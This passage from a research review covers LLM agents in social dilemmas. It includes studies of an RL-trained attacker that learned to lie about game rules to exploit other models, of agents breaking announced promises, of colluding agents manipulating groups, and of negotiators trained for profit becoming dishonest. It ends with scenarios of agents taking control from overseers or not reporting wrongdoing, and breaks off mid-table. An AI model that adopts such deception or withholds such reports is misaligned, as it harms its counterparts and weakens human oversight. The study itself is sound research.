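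Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained one network to produce the updates for another, using many simulated partners whose policies and payoffs they knew. The finished rule does not need that information and learns from the agent's own experience alone. It came first overall in a tournament against earlier shaping methods. However, when the rule played against itself in training, both players received the average of their payoffs, so some of its cooperation may come from that shared reward and not from shaping.

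This makes access to rewards less of an obstacle. A developer can train the agent in simulation and then deploy it with partners it has not encountered, provided that the simulated partners have roughly the same goals as the real ones.

### Whether this is prosocial

Advantage Alignment rewards the agent only for its own payoff, so its reward is not prosocial. The update uses the partner's advantage only to influence the partner's future behaviour, which is why the weight on that advantage turns negative when the partner treats the agent badly. Foerster and colleagues accurately wrote that their LOLA agents "learn to cooperate out of self-interest".

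An agent that cooperates because cooperation increases its own reward does not have to choose between serving its principal and cooperating with its partner. Its cooperation also doesn't depend on a moral preference that a company might want to train away. In the LOLA experiments, each player received more reward by switching from ordinary learning to LOLA, whichever method the other used.

These methods give an agent no reason to treat anyone well who cannot reward or punish it. Even the Advantage Alignment agents took somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators. People outside the game cannot affect the agent's payoff, so their losses never enter the training update. In the earlier example of two sellers, the same training would teach both to keep prices high at the buyers' expense.

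## Exploitation through moves, promises and persuasion

An agent's exploitability is how much it loses to an opponent that wants to take advantage of it. This can be measured as $v - u$, where $u$ is the agent's average payoff per round against that opponent and $v$ is what it would get per round if both players always defected. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round. An unconditional cooperator gets 0 points a round against a player who always defects, so its exploitability is 1. Tit-for-tat averages 0.9 points against the same player over ten rounds, so its exploitability is 0.1.

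How well an agent resists exploitation depends on its opponent. A scripted defector is the easiest to withstand because it doesn't look for weaknesses. Tit-for-two-tats does well against a scripted defector but loses to a partner who defects every second round. An experimenter can find weaknesses like this by freezing the agent and training an opponent against it. The hardest test also lets that opponent talk to the agent and change its beliefs.

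A trained opponent can still do less harm than a scripted one, because it is trained only to maximize its own score. In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, it does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, which leaves tit-for-tat with an average of 2.7 points a round. Piche and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define outside zero-sum games, so they tested their agents against particular opponents. Such tests can reveal weaknesses but cannot rule them out.

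### Play against defectors and cooperators

In the bargaining game Split No-Comm, Piche and colleagues scripted the cooperator and the defector. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so they instead trained the defectors on their own payoffs and the cooperators on the sum of both players' payoffs. The table shows average points per round.

| Game | First player | Second player | First gets | Second gets |
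|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-Split | Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| | Cooperator | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| | Advantage Alignment | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| | Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Split No-Comm | Defector | Defector | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| | Cooperator | Defector | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| | Advantage Alignment | Defector | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| | Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |

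The cooperators' exploitability is 10 points in Trust-and-Split and 14.2 in Split No-Comm, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 for the Advantage Alignment agents. In Trust-and-Split, a defector also scores less against an Advantage Alignment agent than a cooperator does (30.0 points versus 37.1).

Defectors gained very little by exploiting cooperators in Trust-and-Split. Two cooperators get 49.9 points each. Defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's score by 0.7 points and lowers the cooperator's by 32.4. That loss is larger than expected, because a cooperator that claimed all ten coins whenever it had the better hand would still get half of them from a greedy partner, for an average of 25 points. These agents averaged 17.5, so they must sometimes have claimed less. They had trained only with cooperative partners and may have misread one that behaved differently.

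The Advantage Alignment agents exploited cooperators too. In Split No-Comm, two cooperators would get about 128 points each, but the Advantage Alignment agents got 134 and left the cooperators with 102.7. Much of this gap probably comes from the two of eight training runs that ended in greedy play. If those two played exactly like defectors, the other six averaged about 131 points and left the cooperators with 114. The same correction in Trust-and-Split makes the result about even, at 43 and 44 points. The agents from the six successful runs therefore exploited cooperators only mildly, but nothing in their training discouraged it.

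### An attacker that learns

Piche and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to earn as many points as it could in Trust-and-Split against a frozen opponent. Their first target was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the attacker began to gain at its opponent's expense, and the gap kept growing. The same happened with GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though they ran that attack only once. Each attack took about 56 hours on one graphics processor, and the one on GPT-5 nano also cost about $300 in fees.

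The attacker learned to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and its opponent held rock, it sometimes said that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that the opponent should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, although anyone who knows the game could have spotted the lie. In one example, it reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether the attacker might be deceiving it. More reasoning might have helped. Both targets are also well behind the frontier models of late 2026.

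Agents trained on their own payoffs told the truth about their hands when they played copies of themselves. The payoffs explain the difference, for example, when a partner believes every message and gives all the coins to whoever claims the better hand.

| What the attacker does | Attacker gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth and cooperates | 50 | 50 |
| Tells the truth and claims all the coins | 52.5 | 25 |
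| Always says it has the better hand and claims all the coins | 55 | 0 |

A selfish learner gains nothing by lying to a greedy copy of itself, but it can gain by lying to a trusting partner. An agent that was honest in self-play may therefore become dishonest with such a partner.

The same kind of attack failed against the Advantage Alignment agents. In eight runs of about 12 hours each, the attackers learned to cooperate because that earned them more. They could send any message, so this is also some evidence that the agents resist persuasion. But in Trust-and-Split, an agent can check each statement as soon as the round ends. The defence would be weaker in most real negotiations, where a buyer never learns the seller's true costs.

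### How messages work on a cooperative agent

Game theorists call a promise to cooperate *cheap talk* when making or breaking it doesn't itself change a player's payoff. A selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma wants its partner to cooperate whether or not it plans to cooperate itself, so it will make the promise either way. The promise can still influence an agent that cooperates only when it expects cooperation in return. For example, an inequity-averse agent may cooperate if the promise makes it confident enough that its partner will too. The promise makes no difference to an unconditional cooperator, which would have cooperated anyway.

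Excuses can weaken reciprocity. If an agent that plays generous tit-for-tat also forgives every defection that comes with an apology, a partner who always apologises can keep defecting without retaliation.

An appeal to fairness works by changing the agent's estimate of who has more. Suppose an inequity-averse agent with β above 1/2 and another player have 30 points each, and the other player falsely says that it has only 10. The agent will give it 10 points, believing that this leaves them with 20 each, when it actually leaves the agent with 20 and the liar with 40. An agent that maximises the sum of payoffs has a similar weakness, because it gives things to whoever says they value them most.

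These effects follow from the rewards, but there seems to be no direct test of them. A direct test would train a language model on a prosocial reward, freeze it, and then train a talking opponent to exploit it. The attack on the Advantage Alignment agents comes closest, but those agents learned from a selfish reward. The cooperators in Trust-and-Split had a prosocial reward, but the defectors they met had not trained against them. The test should not take much compute, since each attack on an Advantage Alignment agent took half a day on one processor.

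Related experiments suggest that persuasion would have some effect. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024), one model tried to change another's decision about a moral dilemma in a four-turn conversation. The two most easily persuaded models, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, changed their decisions in almost half of the ambiguous cases. Persuasion had little effect in clear cases. With Llama 3.1 70B as the persuader, Claude 3 Haiku's likelihood of choosing an action changed by an average of 0.49 in ambiguous cases and 0.06 in clear ones. These models are old and had no special training in cooperation. But whether to forgive a partner or trust a stranger is often ambiguous, so many of an agent's decisions may be open to persuasion.

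*Colosseum* (2026) studied groups in which some agents secretly colluded and tried to influence the rest. The colluding agents could present a bad choice as helpful, claim authority, or describe an action as a favour and ask for something in return. At least one of these tactics helped them in nearly every set-up, and presenting bad choices as helpful worked most consistently. Successful persuasion relied on false claims that were hard to verify. Appeals to favours are a particular concern for reciprocal agents, because they have learned to return favours. These agents should count only benefits they can observe.

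Persuasion can also spread cooperation. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained a few "seed" agents to argue for cooperative strategies in group discussions, and their ability to persuade carried over to new social dilemmas. But listeners this open to persuasion may also change their strategy in response to bad arguments.

### Broken promises in repeated games

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models keep their word when they have not been trained to lie. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. Each agent then gave each of the others a trust score, which it saw again in the next round.

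No model was consistently honest. GPT-5.2 broke its promises in 97 per cent of cases in one game and 15 per cent in another. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0 to 62 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10 to 99 per cent. In the games with the most broken promises, the models had usually already described the deception in their private plans.

Counting broken promises does not measure exploitation, because a broken promise was not always harmful. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. Llama agents often announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, so they averaged 2.99 points. GPT agents broke their word about as often, but they announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one,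 so they averaged 2.00.

Exploitation appeared when Shi and colleagues mixed the models. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and the others 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama's averages match what it would get if the others always ordered the expensive meal and it ordered the cheap one in only about a third of rounds with GPT and half with Claude.

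Llama did worse when it heard more announcements. When it spoke last, its average fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. The gap did not close over ten rounds, even though Llama could see that the others had broken their promises. An obvious defence is to predict a partner's next move from its past moves and ignore its announcements until they prove reliable.

However, an agent can be reliable without cooperating. When Claude and GPT agents played each other, both at first announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive meal, and their trust scores for each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. Their payoffs stayed at 2 points. An agent that used such scores to decide when to cooperate would have cooperated with agents that were honest about defecting.

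### When lying depends on the task

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found that a model's honesty in one task is a poor guide to its honesty in another. Choosing models that were honest in one task may therefore not protect a developer from exploitation in a different one. The study ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including bargaining, sales and a public goods game. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales. When the researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five settings, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

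Zaman and colleagues also varied the instructions, the incentives and how useful manipulation would be. Instructions and penalties mattered most in settings where models misrepresented their intentions or took manipulative actions. In settings where models made false claims about facts, such as a product's quality, the biggest factor was whether the truth would hurt their chances. With only five settings to compare, the difference between the two groups of settings could be due to chance, but the researchers correctly predicted the result for a sixth in advance.

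In the bargaining game, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them, so each could gain by exaggerating. A penalty large enough to make exaggeration a losing move brought it close to zero in the five reasoning models, but Llama 3.3 70B barely responded. In four other settings, telling a model how its performance would be judged had little effect. A designer can penalise a lie only if something later reveals the truth, so penalties also depend on verification.

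### Negotiators trained for profit

Models that lie without being trained to often do it badly. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had a buyer and a seller exchange messages and price offers for up to six rounds. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and in some games only one side knew the other's limit. A judge scored the informed side's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, yet the informed side usually got the worse deal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, a seller who knew the buyer's limit got 29 per cent of the available gain and the buyer got 70 per cent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side moved towards its opponent's ambitious opening offers.

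Training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on its own profit made it a stronger but less honest negotiator. Trained buyers shifted the price in their favour by 45 per cent of the available gain, and their honesty fell by 0.35 points. Trained sellers shifted it by up to 47 per cent, and their honesty fell by up to 0.72 points. In one set of runs, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

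A program that blocked bids above the buyer's limit would have prevented that loss, however persuasive the seller was. A deal's price was halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price, which could not exceed the bid, so the buyer could pay more than its limit only by bidding more than its limit. Blocking such bids would not have secured the buyer a fair share of the gain, but it requires no training and no judgement about who is lying.

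When one model trained in both roles, the result favoured the seller and some deals failed, which reduced the total gain by up to 14 per cent of what was available. In an example from these runs, the messages stayed as bland as before training and only the offers became more extreme. A monitor should therefore check the offers as well as the messages.

Larger models can learn to negotiate this way too. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned to persuade when trained only on its own payoff. It more than doubled the gains of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, and did well against stronger opponents it had not trained against. Cooperative agents may therefore face skilled negotiators that cost little to train.

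Developers can reduce dishonest persuasion by the attacking agent. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for changing a listener's beliefs, and the rate of fabricated claims rose to more than four times its earlier level. Combining guidance on honest persuasion with a reward penalty for dishonest tactics produced the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty. But a cooperative agent cannot count on its opponent's developer to take these steps.

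### Promises in the form of code

A promise is more credible if the partner can inspect the program that will carry it out. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write Python programs that played for them, and each program could read its opponent's code. After every ten-round game, each model could study its opponent's last program and write a new one of its own.

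The experimenters ran one model, Kimi K2, with three prompts. Cooperative agents tried to score highly without deceiving or exploiting anyone, payoff-seeking agents only tried to score highly, and deceptive agents could mislead their opponents. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and lose 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour.

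All three kinds of agent generally scored highest against cooperative ones, so the cooperative agents gave up a moderate amount to their opponents. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents often wrote defences against the program they had just seen, which probably limited their losses.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, payoff-seeking agents always took over. Simple reciprocity may be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, but the Coin Game requires a program that can recognise a hostile move on a grid. The agents were following prompts, so the results do not show how a model with trained preferences would do.

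This kind of verification also requires the models to understand the code. The best model correctly predicted whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a constant cooperator in 88 per cent of cases, and in 84 per cent after the experimenters replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. But tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both cooperate throughout this test, so a high score does not show that a model can tell which programs retaliate. The method also works only if the submitted program actually makes the decisions. A company's partners cannot read a language model's weights as they would read a program's code, but the company could use a short program for the few decisions that matter most.

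### Training an agent to resist

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to protect the person they act for. The agent should avoid revealing information that the other side could use, such as a tenant's maximum rent, and should base its decisions on reliable evidence, not on false endorsements or invented urgency.

For the first task, the agent answered a question from the other side, and another language model tried to infer the private facts from the answer. A judge compared these guesses with a list of protected facts, giving serious ones up to three times the weight of minor ones. The reward was

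$$R = U - 0.5L,$$

where $U$ measures progress on the task and $L$ is the weighted share of private facts that the opponent could recover. Both range from 0 to 1. An answer that completes the task but reveals everything gets 0.5, while a refusal that achieves nothing gets 0, so the agent cannot do well by staying silent.

In the second task, the agent chose between options after reading a mixture of genuine and manipulative material. It got a reward of 1 for the right choice with well-supported reasons, 0.5 for the right choice with unsupported ones, and −0.5 or less for the wrong choice. Huang and colleagues trained the agent on both tasks with GRPO.

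| Model | Private information leaked | Task progress | Right choice despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% → 19% | 52% → 60% | 54% → 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% → 6% | 58% → 63% | 59% → 71% |
| Marin 8B | 57% → 13% | 51% → 62% | 52% → 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (no loyalty training) | 11% | 66% | 88% |

Leakage was 23 percentage points higher when training did not use the opponent's guesses and the judge instead checked answers directly against the list of private facts. Against a new opponent, Claude Haiku 4.5, the two models tested kept more than 80 per cent of their reduction in leakage. The agents did not protect information by lying more. In samples of 500 answers from each model, at most 3.1 per cent contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training.

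Resistance to manipulation improved less reliably. A prompt telling the untrained Qwen model to reason about loyalty raised its share of right choices to 73 per cent, more than training did. Some of the improvement in the quality of the reasons came from the model giving fewer of them. The trained Qwen model did no worse on tests of mathematics and story understanding than before training, but Huang and colleagues checked only one training run.

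This training may conflict with cooperation, because the reward gives no weight to the other side's gains and cooperation sometimes depends on sharing private information. In Trust-and-Split, two players who hide their hands cannot tell who values the coins more. If they split the coins equally, they average 27.5 points each, the same as two defectors. An agent that never reveals what it wants may therefore avoid exploitation but lose everything it could have gained from cooperating. A better rule would be to share such information with partners who have used it fairly before, starting with small stakes.

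The opponents in *Loyal Agents* also did not learn, and the manipulative material was fixed in advance. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) tested a learned attack, in which one member of a group studied records of the others' conversations and trained itself to steer them towards a bad decision. Training the other agents on examples of the attack largely removed the effect of both this attack and the strongest earlier one. This is promising for cooperative agents too, but an attacker can train again once the defence is in place, so a developer would need to repeat the test with a new attacker each time.

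## Transfer from the training game to other games and text environments

A model that learns to cooperate in one game is useful in practice only if it also cooperates in situations it wasn't trained on. Whether it does so depends on what it learned.

### Four things a model could have learned

A model that cooperates in every round of the prisoner's dilemma after training may have learned to respond to a label, for example by answering action1 whenever the prompt offers it, or to a position, for example by choosing the first option. It may have learned a strategy, such as always making the move that gives the other player more. Or it may have learned to give weight to the other player's payoff, and so compare what each move is worth to both players.

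All four look the same in training. Changing the payoffs is the most revealing way to tell them apart. The table gives example payoffs for four games with the same two moves, counting only your own points. The last two columns apply regardless of what the other player does.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect | Best for you | Best for joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
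| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Harmony | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Deadlock | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | Defect | Defect |
| Compromise | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Defect | Defect |

In Deadlock, cooperating loses you 3 points and gains the other player only 1, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the other player gains more than you lose. An agent that always gives the other player more will cooperate in both games, while an agent that maximizes the joint payoff will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and defect in Deadlock.

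Each candidate predicts a different set of answers across four tests:

| Test | Label habit | First-option rule | Always cooperating | Concern for joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels, cooperation still first | No clear preference | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Old labels, cooperation second | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Deadlock with new labels, cooperation first | No clear preference | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
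| Dilemma in words, new labels, cooperation second | No clear preference | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Changing the labels alone rules out only the first candidate. The test in words can catch a failure that the table does not show. A model that has learned to add the two numbers in each cell would pass every numerical test and still not know what to do about a dirty flat. If the strategy is conditional, like tit-for-tat, the experimenter also has to vary the partner's last move.

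An and Du object that the games Tennant and colleagues used for testing were too similar to the training game to show generalisation. The objection is fair, although one of those games required defection for the best joint result, and the utilitarian agents failed it.

### What the wording does before any training

Models with no game training respond to labels and wording, so experimenters testing transfer should also give the test prompts to the original model. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Llama-3-8B cooperated in 2 per cent of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma. When the experimenters presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, it cooperated in 51 per cent of rounds on average. When they also doubled each payoff and added one to it, which does not change the best move, it always cooperated. An experimenter who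 trained this model on one prompt and tested it on another could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of training.

The three larger models always cooperated in the named game, but cooperated only 0 to 39 per cent of the time in six randomly generated social dilemmas with moves called Circle and Square. The experimenters also estimated which move Llama-3-8B favoured after each layer. In six games with neutral labels, the pattern across layers depended on which label came first in the prompt, not on the type of game. The model may therefore be somewhat sensitive to label order before it is trained to cooperate.

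### Training on one game at a time

Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, measured transfer between 15 games. They fine-tuned 49 open models of up to 3 billion parameters on each game separately, with 20,000 examples and varied payoffs. They labeled the moves with random letters and shuffled their order so that models could not benefit from favoring a particular label or the first option.

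The examples taught equilibrium play rather than cooperation, so in the prisoner's dilemma the right answer was always to defect. Where a game had several equilibria, Caiata and colleagues chose the one in which players randomise. In the stag hunt with the payoffs used earlier, that means each hunter hunts the stag half the time and averages 2 points, when both could have had 4.

Each trained model then played 2,000 new instances of every game. Caiata and colleagues calculated the mean squared error $E$ between the model's probabilities and the equilibrium's, and scored transfer as

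$$\log\frac{E_{\text{before}} + 0.003}{E_{\text{after}} + 0.003}.$$

A model that gives two moves a 50 per cent probability each has an error of 0.25 if one move is always right. If training on another game cuts the error to 0.05, the score is about 1.6. A negative score means the training made the model worse.

The pairing of training game and test game explained 77 per cent of the variation in these scores, and the choice of model explained only 3 per cent. Training on the prisoner's dilemma, Deadlock or Compromise transferred to the other two about as well as training transferred between any games in the study. Training on these three did not transfer meaningfully to Harmony, nor did training on Harmony transfer meaningfully to them.

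The models' failure in Harmony fits a crude rule, which is to choose the move that leaves you ahead if the two players choose differently. This rule gives the right answer in the first three games and the wrong one in Harmony. A model that instead looked for the move that has the higher payoff whatever the other player does would have cooperated in Harmony. The crude rule cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a model that followed it strictly would have become much worse at Harmony.

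Some of the measured transfer may come from models becoming less confident rather than learning strategy. One of the best games to train on was pure coordination, where the target is always 50 per cent for each move, so a model can learn it without reading the payoffs. Learning to split probability evenly could raise its scores elsewhere, because an even split never has an error above 0.25 in a two-move game, whereas a confidently wrong answer has an error of 1. Lower confidence doesn't explain the link between the prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock, where the right answer is always a single move.

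The results are mildly discouraging for prosocial training. For a learner with a utilitarian reward, the prisoner's dilemma is much like Harmony, which was one of the three weakest games to train on. But Caiata and colleagues never trained a model to cooperate at its own expense. Their design could test this directly by replacing the equilibrium answer with the move that maximizes the joint payoff, then checking whether a model trained on the prisoner's dilemma defects in Deadlock.

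Experience of other games can also lower agents' payoffs. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), playing a series of progressively more complex games lowered agents' payoffs in a repeated public goods game with punishment by 27.4 per cent. In a four-player stag hunt, the simpler measure of letting players send a single word before the game raised cooperation from 0 to 48.3 per cent.

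### From numerical games to text environments

The best evidence for transfer beyond games comes from *Pedagogical Games* (ICML 2026), which used explicit moral rewards to fine-tune a language model on numerical multiplayer games that contained no moral language. The model then took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in interactive environments unrelated to the games.

The improvement occurred only when the training games were repeated public goods games and the complexity of the environment matched the model's ability. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not produce it.

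A habit tied to game labels can't explain this result if the new environments don't contain those labels. A general side effect of fine-tuning is also less likely, since training on the two-player games should have had the same effect. However, an agent can take fewer harmful actions because it has become more timid or gets less done. Comparing how far the agents progress with their tasks could rule this out. The most useful comparison would be a model trained on the same public goods games for its own payoff, because it would show whether the moral reward mattered or only the game.

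The second condition makes sense if the model learns by reinforcement. With GRPO, for example, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same reward. This happens when a game is so hard that every attempt fails or so easy that every attempt succeeds. In an easy game, the model may also be able to earn the full reward by using a shortcut.

This may be why the model's ability matters in *Pedagogical Games*, while the choice of model made little difference in Caiata and colleagues' experiments. Their supervised training supplied an answer for every example, so even a weak model had something to learn from. Their models were also all small.

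### Why groups might teach what pairs do not

The size of the benefit to others is probably not the reason, because others gain three times what a cooperator gives up in both examples so far, the four-player public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma.

In a two-player game, an agent can do well by copying its partner's last move. In a group, the other players may all have done different things, so the agent has to respond to the group as a whole or contribute regardless. Copying is of little use in a text environment where no partner has made a move to copy, but a rule such as "accept a small loss when others gain more" still makes sense there.

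Another difference is that many harmful actions in a text environment affect characters who cannot retaliate, so fear of retaliation gives an agent no reason to spare them. In a public goods game, a moral reward that counts contributors' losses teaches the agent not to harm people who have done nothing to it.

The third possibility is that a model has to learn something more general when a game has too many possible histories to memorise an answer to each, whatever the number of players. A prisoner's dilemma that shows one earlier round has only four possible histories, so a model can memorise an answer to each. If four players can each give any whole number from 0 to 10, the previous round could have gone in 14,641 ways.

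Training on two more games would help decide between these explanations: a two-player public goods game with many possible contributions, and a four-player game in which each player can only give everything or nothing. If training on the first game transfers and training on the second does not, variety in the possible contributions matters more than the presence of a group. This would be useful for developers to know, because adding variety to a two-player game is easier than training several models together.

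### A direction for generosity inside the model

If cooperation in different games depends on the same internal representation, training in one game could plausibly affect the others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for such a representation in Llama-3.1-8B. They started with the dictator game, in which one player divides $100 and the other has no say.

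The model gave away 49 per cent of the money when told it was a "generous" decision maker and 22 per cent when told it was a "selfish" one. The two prompts differed only in that word. With neither word, it gave away 46 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. They picked 2,048 features that differed in the same direction between the generous and selfish prompts across nine wordings. Some of these were more active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning. When the researchers set that group to its values under the selfish prompt, the generous model gave away 10.3 percentage points less. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen features from outside the group made a difference of only 0.6 points.

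Finally, they combined 655 of the features into one direction $f$ for each layer, and added it to the model's internal state $h$ while the model answered a neutral prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha f.$$

With α = 1, the model gave more in the dictator game, contributed more in a four-player public goods game with a doubled pot, and made higher offers in the ultimatum game. As the sender in the trust game, it passed on 43.2 per cent of its money instead of 16.4 per cent. With α = −1, it passed on only 2.8 per cent. The same direction had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles.

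This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same internal features in several games, but weaker evidence that those features represent concern for others. In one version of the dictator game, the other player received only a quarter of what the model gave away. An agent that cared about the joint payoff would give nothing, because each dollar given reduces the total by 75 cents. Adding the direction made the model give more. In the ultimatum game, it also raised the lowest offer the model would accept. Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so concern for the other player should have made the model accept lower offers. A preference for equal splits would explain the higher minimum better.

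A still simpler explanation is that the direction favours certain numbers. In all these games, the model answered with a whole number, and a larger number meant a more generous or fairer choice. Some of the features directly promoted words such as "zero" and "0", and others promoted "split" and "50". The arithmetic puzzles are only a partial check, because each has one correct answer and the model may have given it too high a probability for moderate steering to change the response. A better check would be to ask the model how much it would keep, so that a generous answer is a smaller number.

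A direction that increases cooperation in one game can reduce it in another. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports that pushing Llama-3-8B along one direction made it more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, the same intervention made the model more likely to choose the hare, which is the less cooperative option. It had no effect at moderate strengths in a game like Bach or Stravinsky, and no reliable effect in a zero-sum game.

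Zhang and colleagues changed the model's internal state while it answered, without training it. Training in a public goods game might strengthen the features they found, or it might change the model's choices in some other way. Researchers could test this by measuring how active these features are before and after training on a prosocial reward. If the features became more active in both the training game and unrelated text environments, that would be much stronger evidence of a common disposition than similar scores in two matrix games.

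## Effects on ordinary assistant behaviour and on reporting to humans

If cooperative training changes a model's behaviour in general, the change should also appear in everyday work, when the model gives advice, judges whether a request is harmless, works with other agents or learns something its overseers ought to know. Some changes would be welcome, such as the drop in harmful actions in text environments after training on public goods games. But a model could also become too trusting, flatter its users, or keep problems within its team when it should tell a human.

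### Training whole teams on a shared reward

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters, to work in teams. The 147 training environments included mathematical proofs, software projects, scientific research and betting simulations. Copies of the model filled every role. One acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight specialists, who shared files and a message board.

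The program compared each team's total reward with the totals from other attempts at the same task, as in GRPO, and gave the same credit to every word written by any team member. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, gave teams a reason to divide the work.

Members of such a team all have the same interests, so training never rewarded an agent for giving something up for someone else. The model could have learned a general concern for others or just how to get a job done with colleagues, and either would have earned the same reward. Testing it in games where interests conflict can show which it learned.

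Teamwork did improve, with the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rising from 10 per cent to nearly 60 per cent. The longer time limit may explain part of this, since specialists have more chances to help in a five-hour project than in a two-hour one. It cannot explain the increase in peer review, because teams wrote roughly three times as much review text per hour of work.

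### Cooperation outside the team

Zarov and colleagues then tested the model on several games at ten points in training, from step 50 to the last step, 200. In a public goods game, the agents contributed 49 per cent of their money at step 50, 81 per cent at step 100, 31 per cent at step 150 and 51 per cent at the end. They were generous in the opening round at every stage, but from step 150 on, 71 per cent of games ended with nobody contributing, compared with 23 per cent at step 100. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout training.

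The stag hunt had eight players and three rounds. A hunt succeeded only if at least six players chose the stag, while a player who chose the hare was sure of 4 tokens. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent, and the average number of successful hunts fell from 2.97 to 1.47.

The two declines mean different things. The agents that chose the hare seem to have lost confidence in each other. Even an agent that cared only about the group's total would choose the hare if it expected fewer than five others to join the hunt, because joining a failed hunt loses the group 4 tokens. The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. As training went on, they mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but their reasoning did not become more openly selfish.

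Doubt about whether others will cooperate is a weaker reason to hold back in the public goods game, because each contribution raises the group's total whatever anyone else does. A model that had learned to maximise that total would have contributed everything, but Avalon-M1-Mini ended up contributing half, about as much as at step 50.

Another test had two rival teams. Each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, spend them to hurt the other team, or put them in a common pool that benefited everyone. Spending against the other team fell from 56 per cent of tokens to between 10 and 12 per cent by the end. But the agents mostly kept the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team, and never put more than 1 per cent into the common pool.

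Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation became more conditional. It persisted where someone enforced it or where it brought a benefit within the game, and it declined where it depended on trust. The results are good evidence that rewarding a team does not by itself produce a general willingness to cooperate. They are weaker evidence that the team reward caused the declines, because no comparison run trained the same model alone on the same tasks. The results also depend heavily on when training stops, given the swing from 81 to 31 per cent within 50 steps.

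### Refusing without reporting

Three further scenarios gave the agents a chance to do something seriously wrong and a way to tell a human about it. In one, the agents could take control from the human committee in charge of them. In another, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. In the last, accomplices pressed the agents to join a cyberattack that would help them with an evaluation. Zarov and colleagues based these scenarios on an incident in July 2026 in which isolated agents coordinated and none alerted a human. They ran each scenario 30 times at each of the ten points in training.

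| Scenario | Refused to take part | Reported at step 50 | Reported later |
|---|---|---|---|
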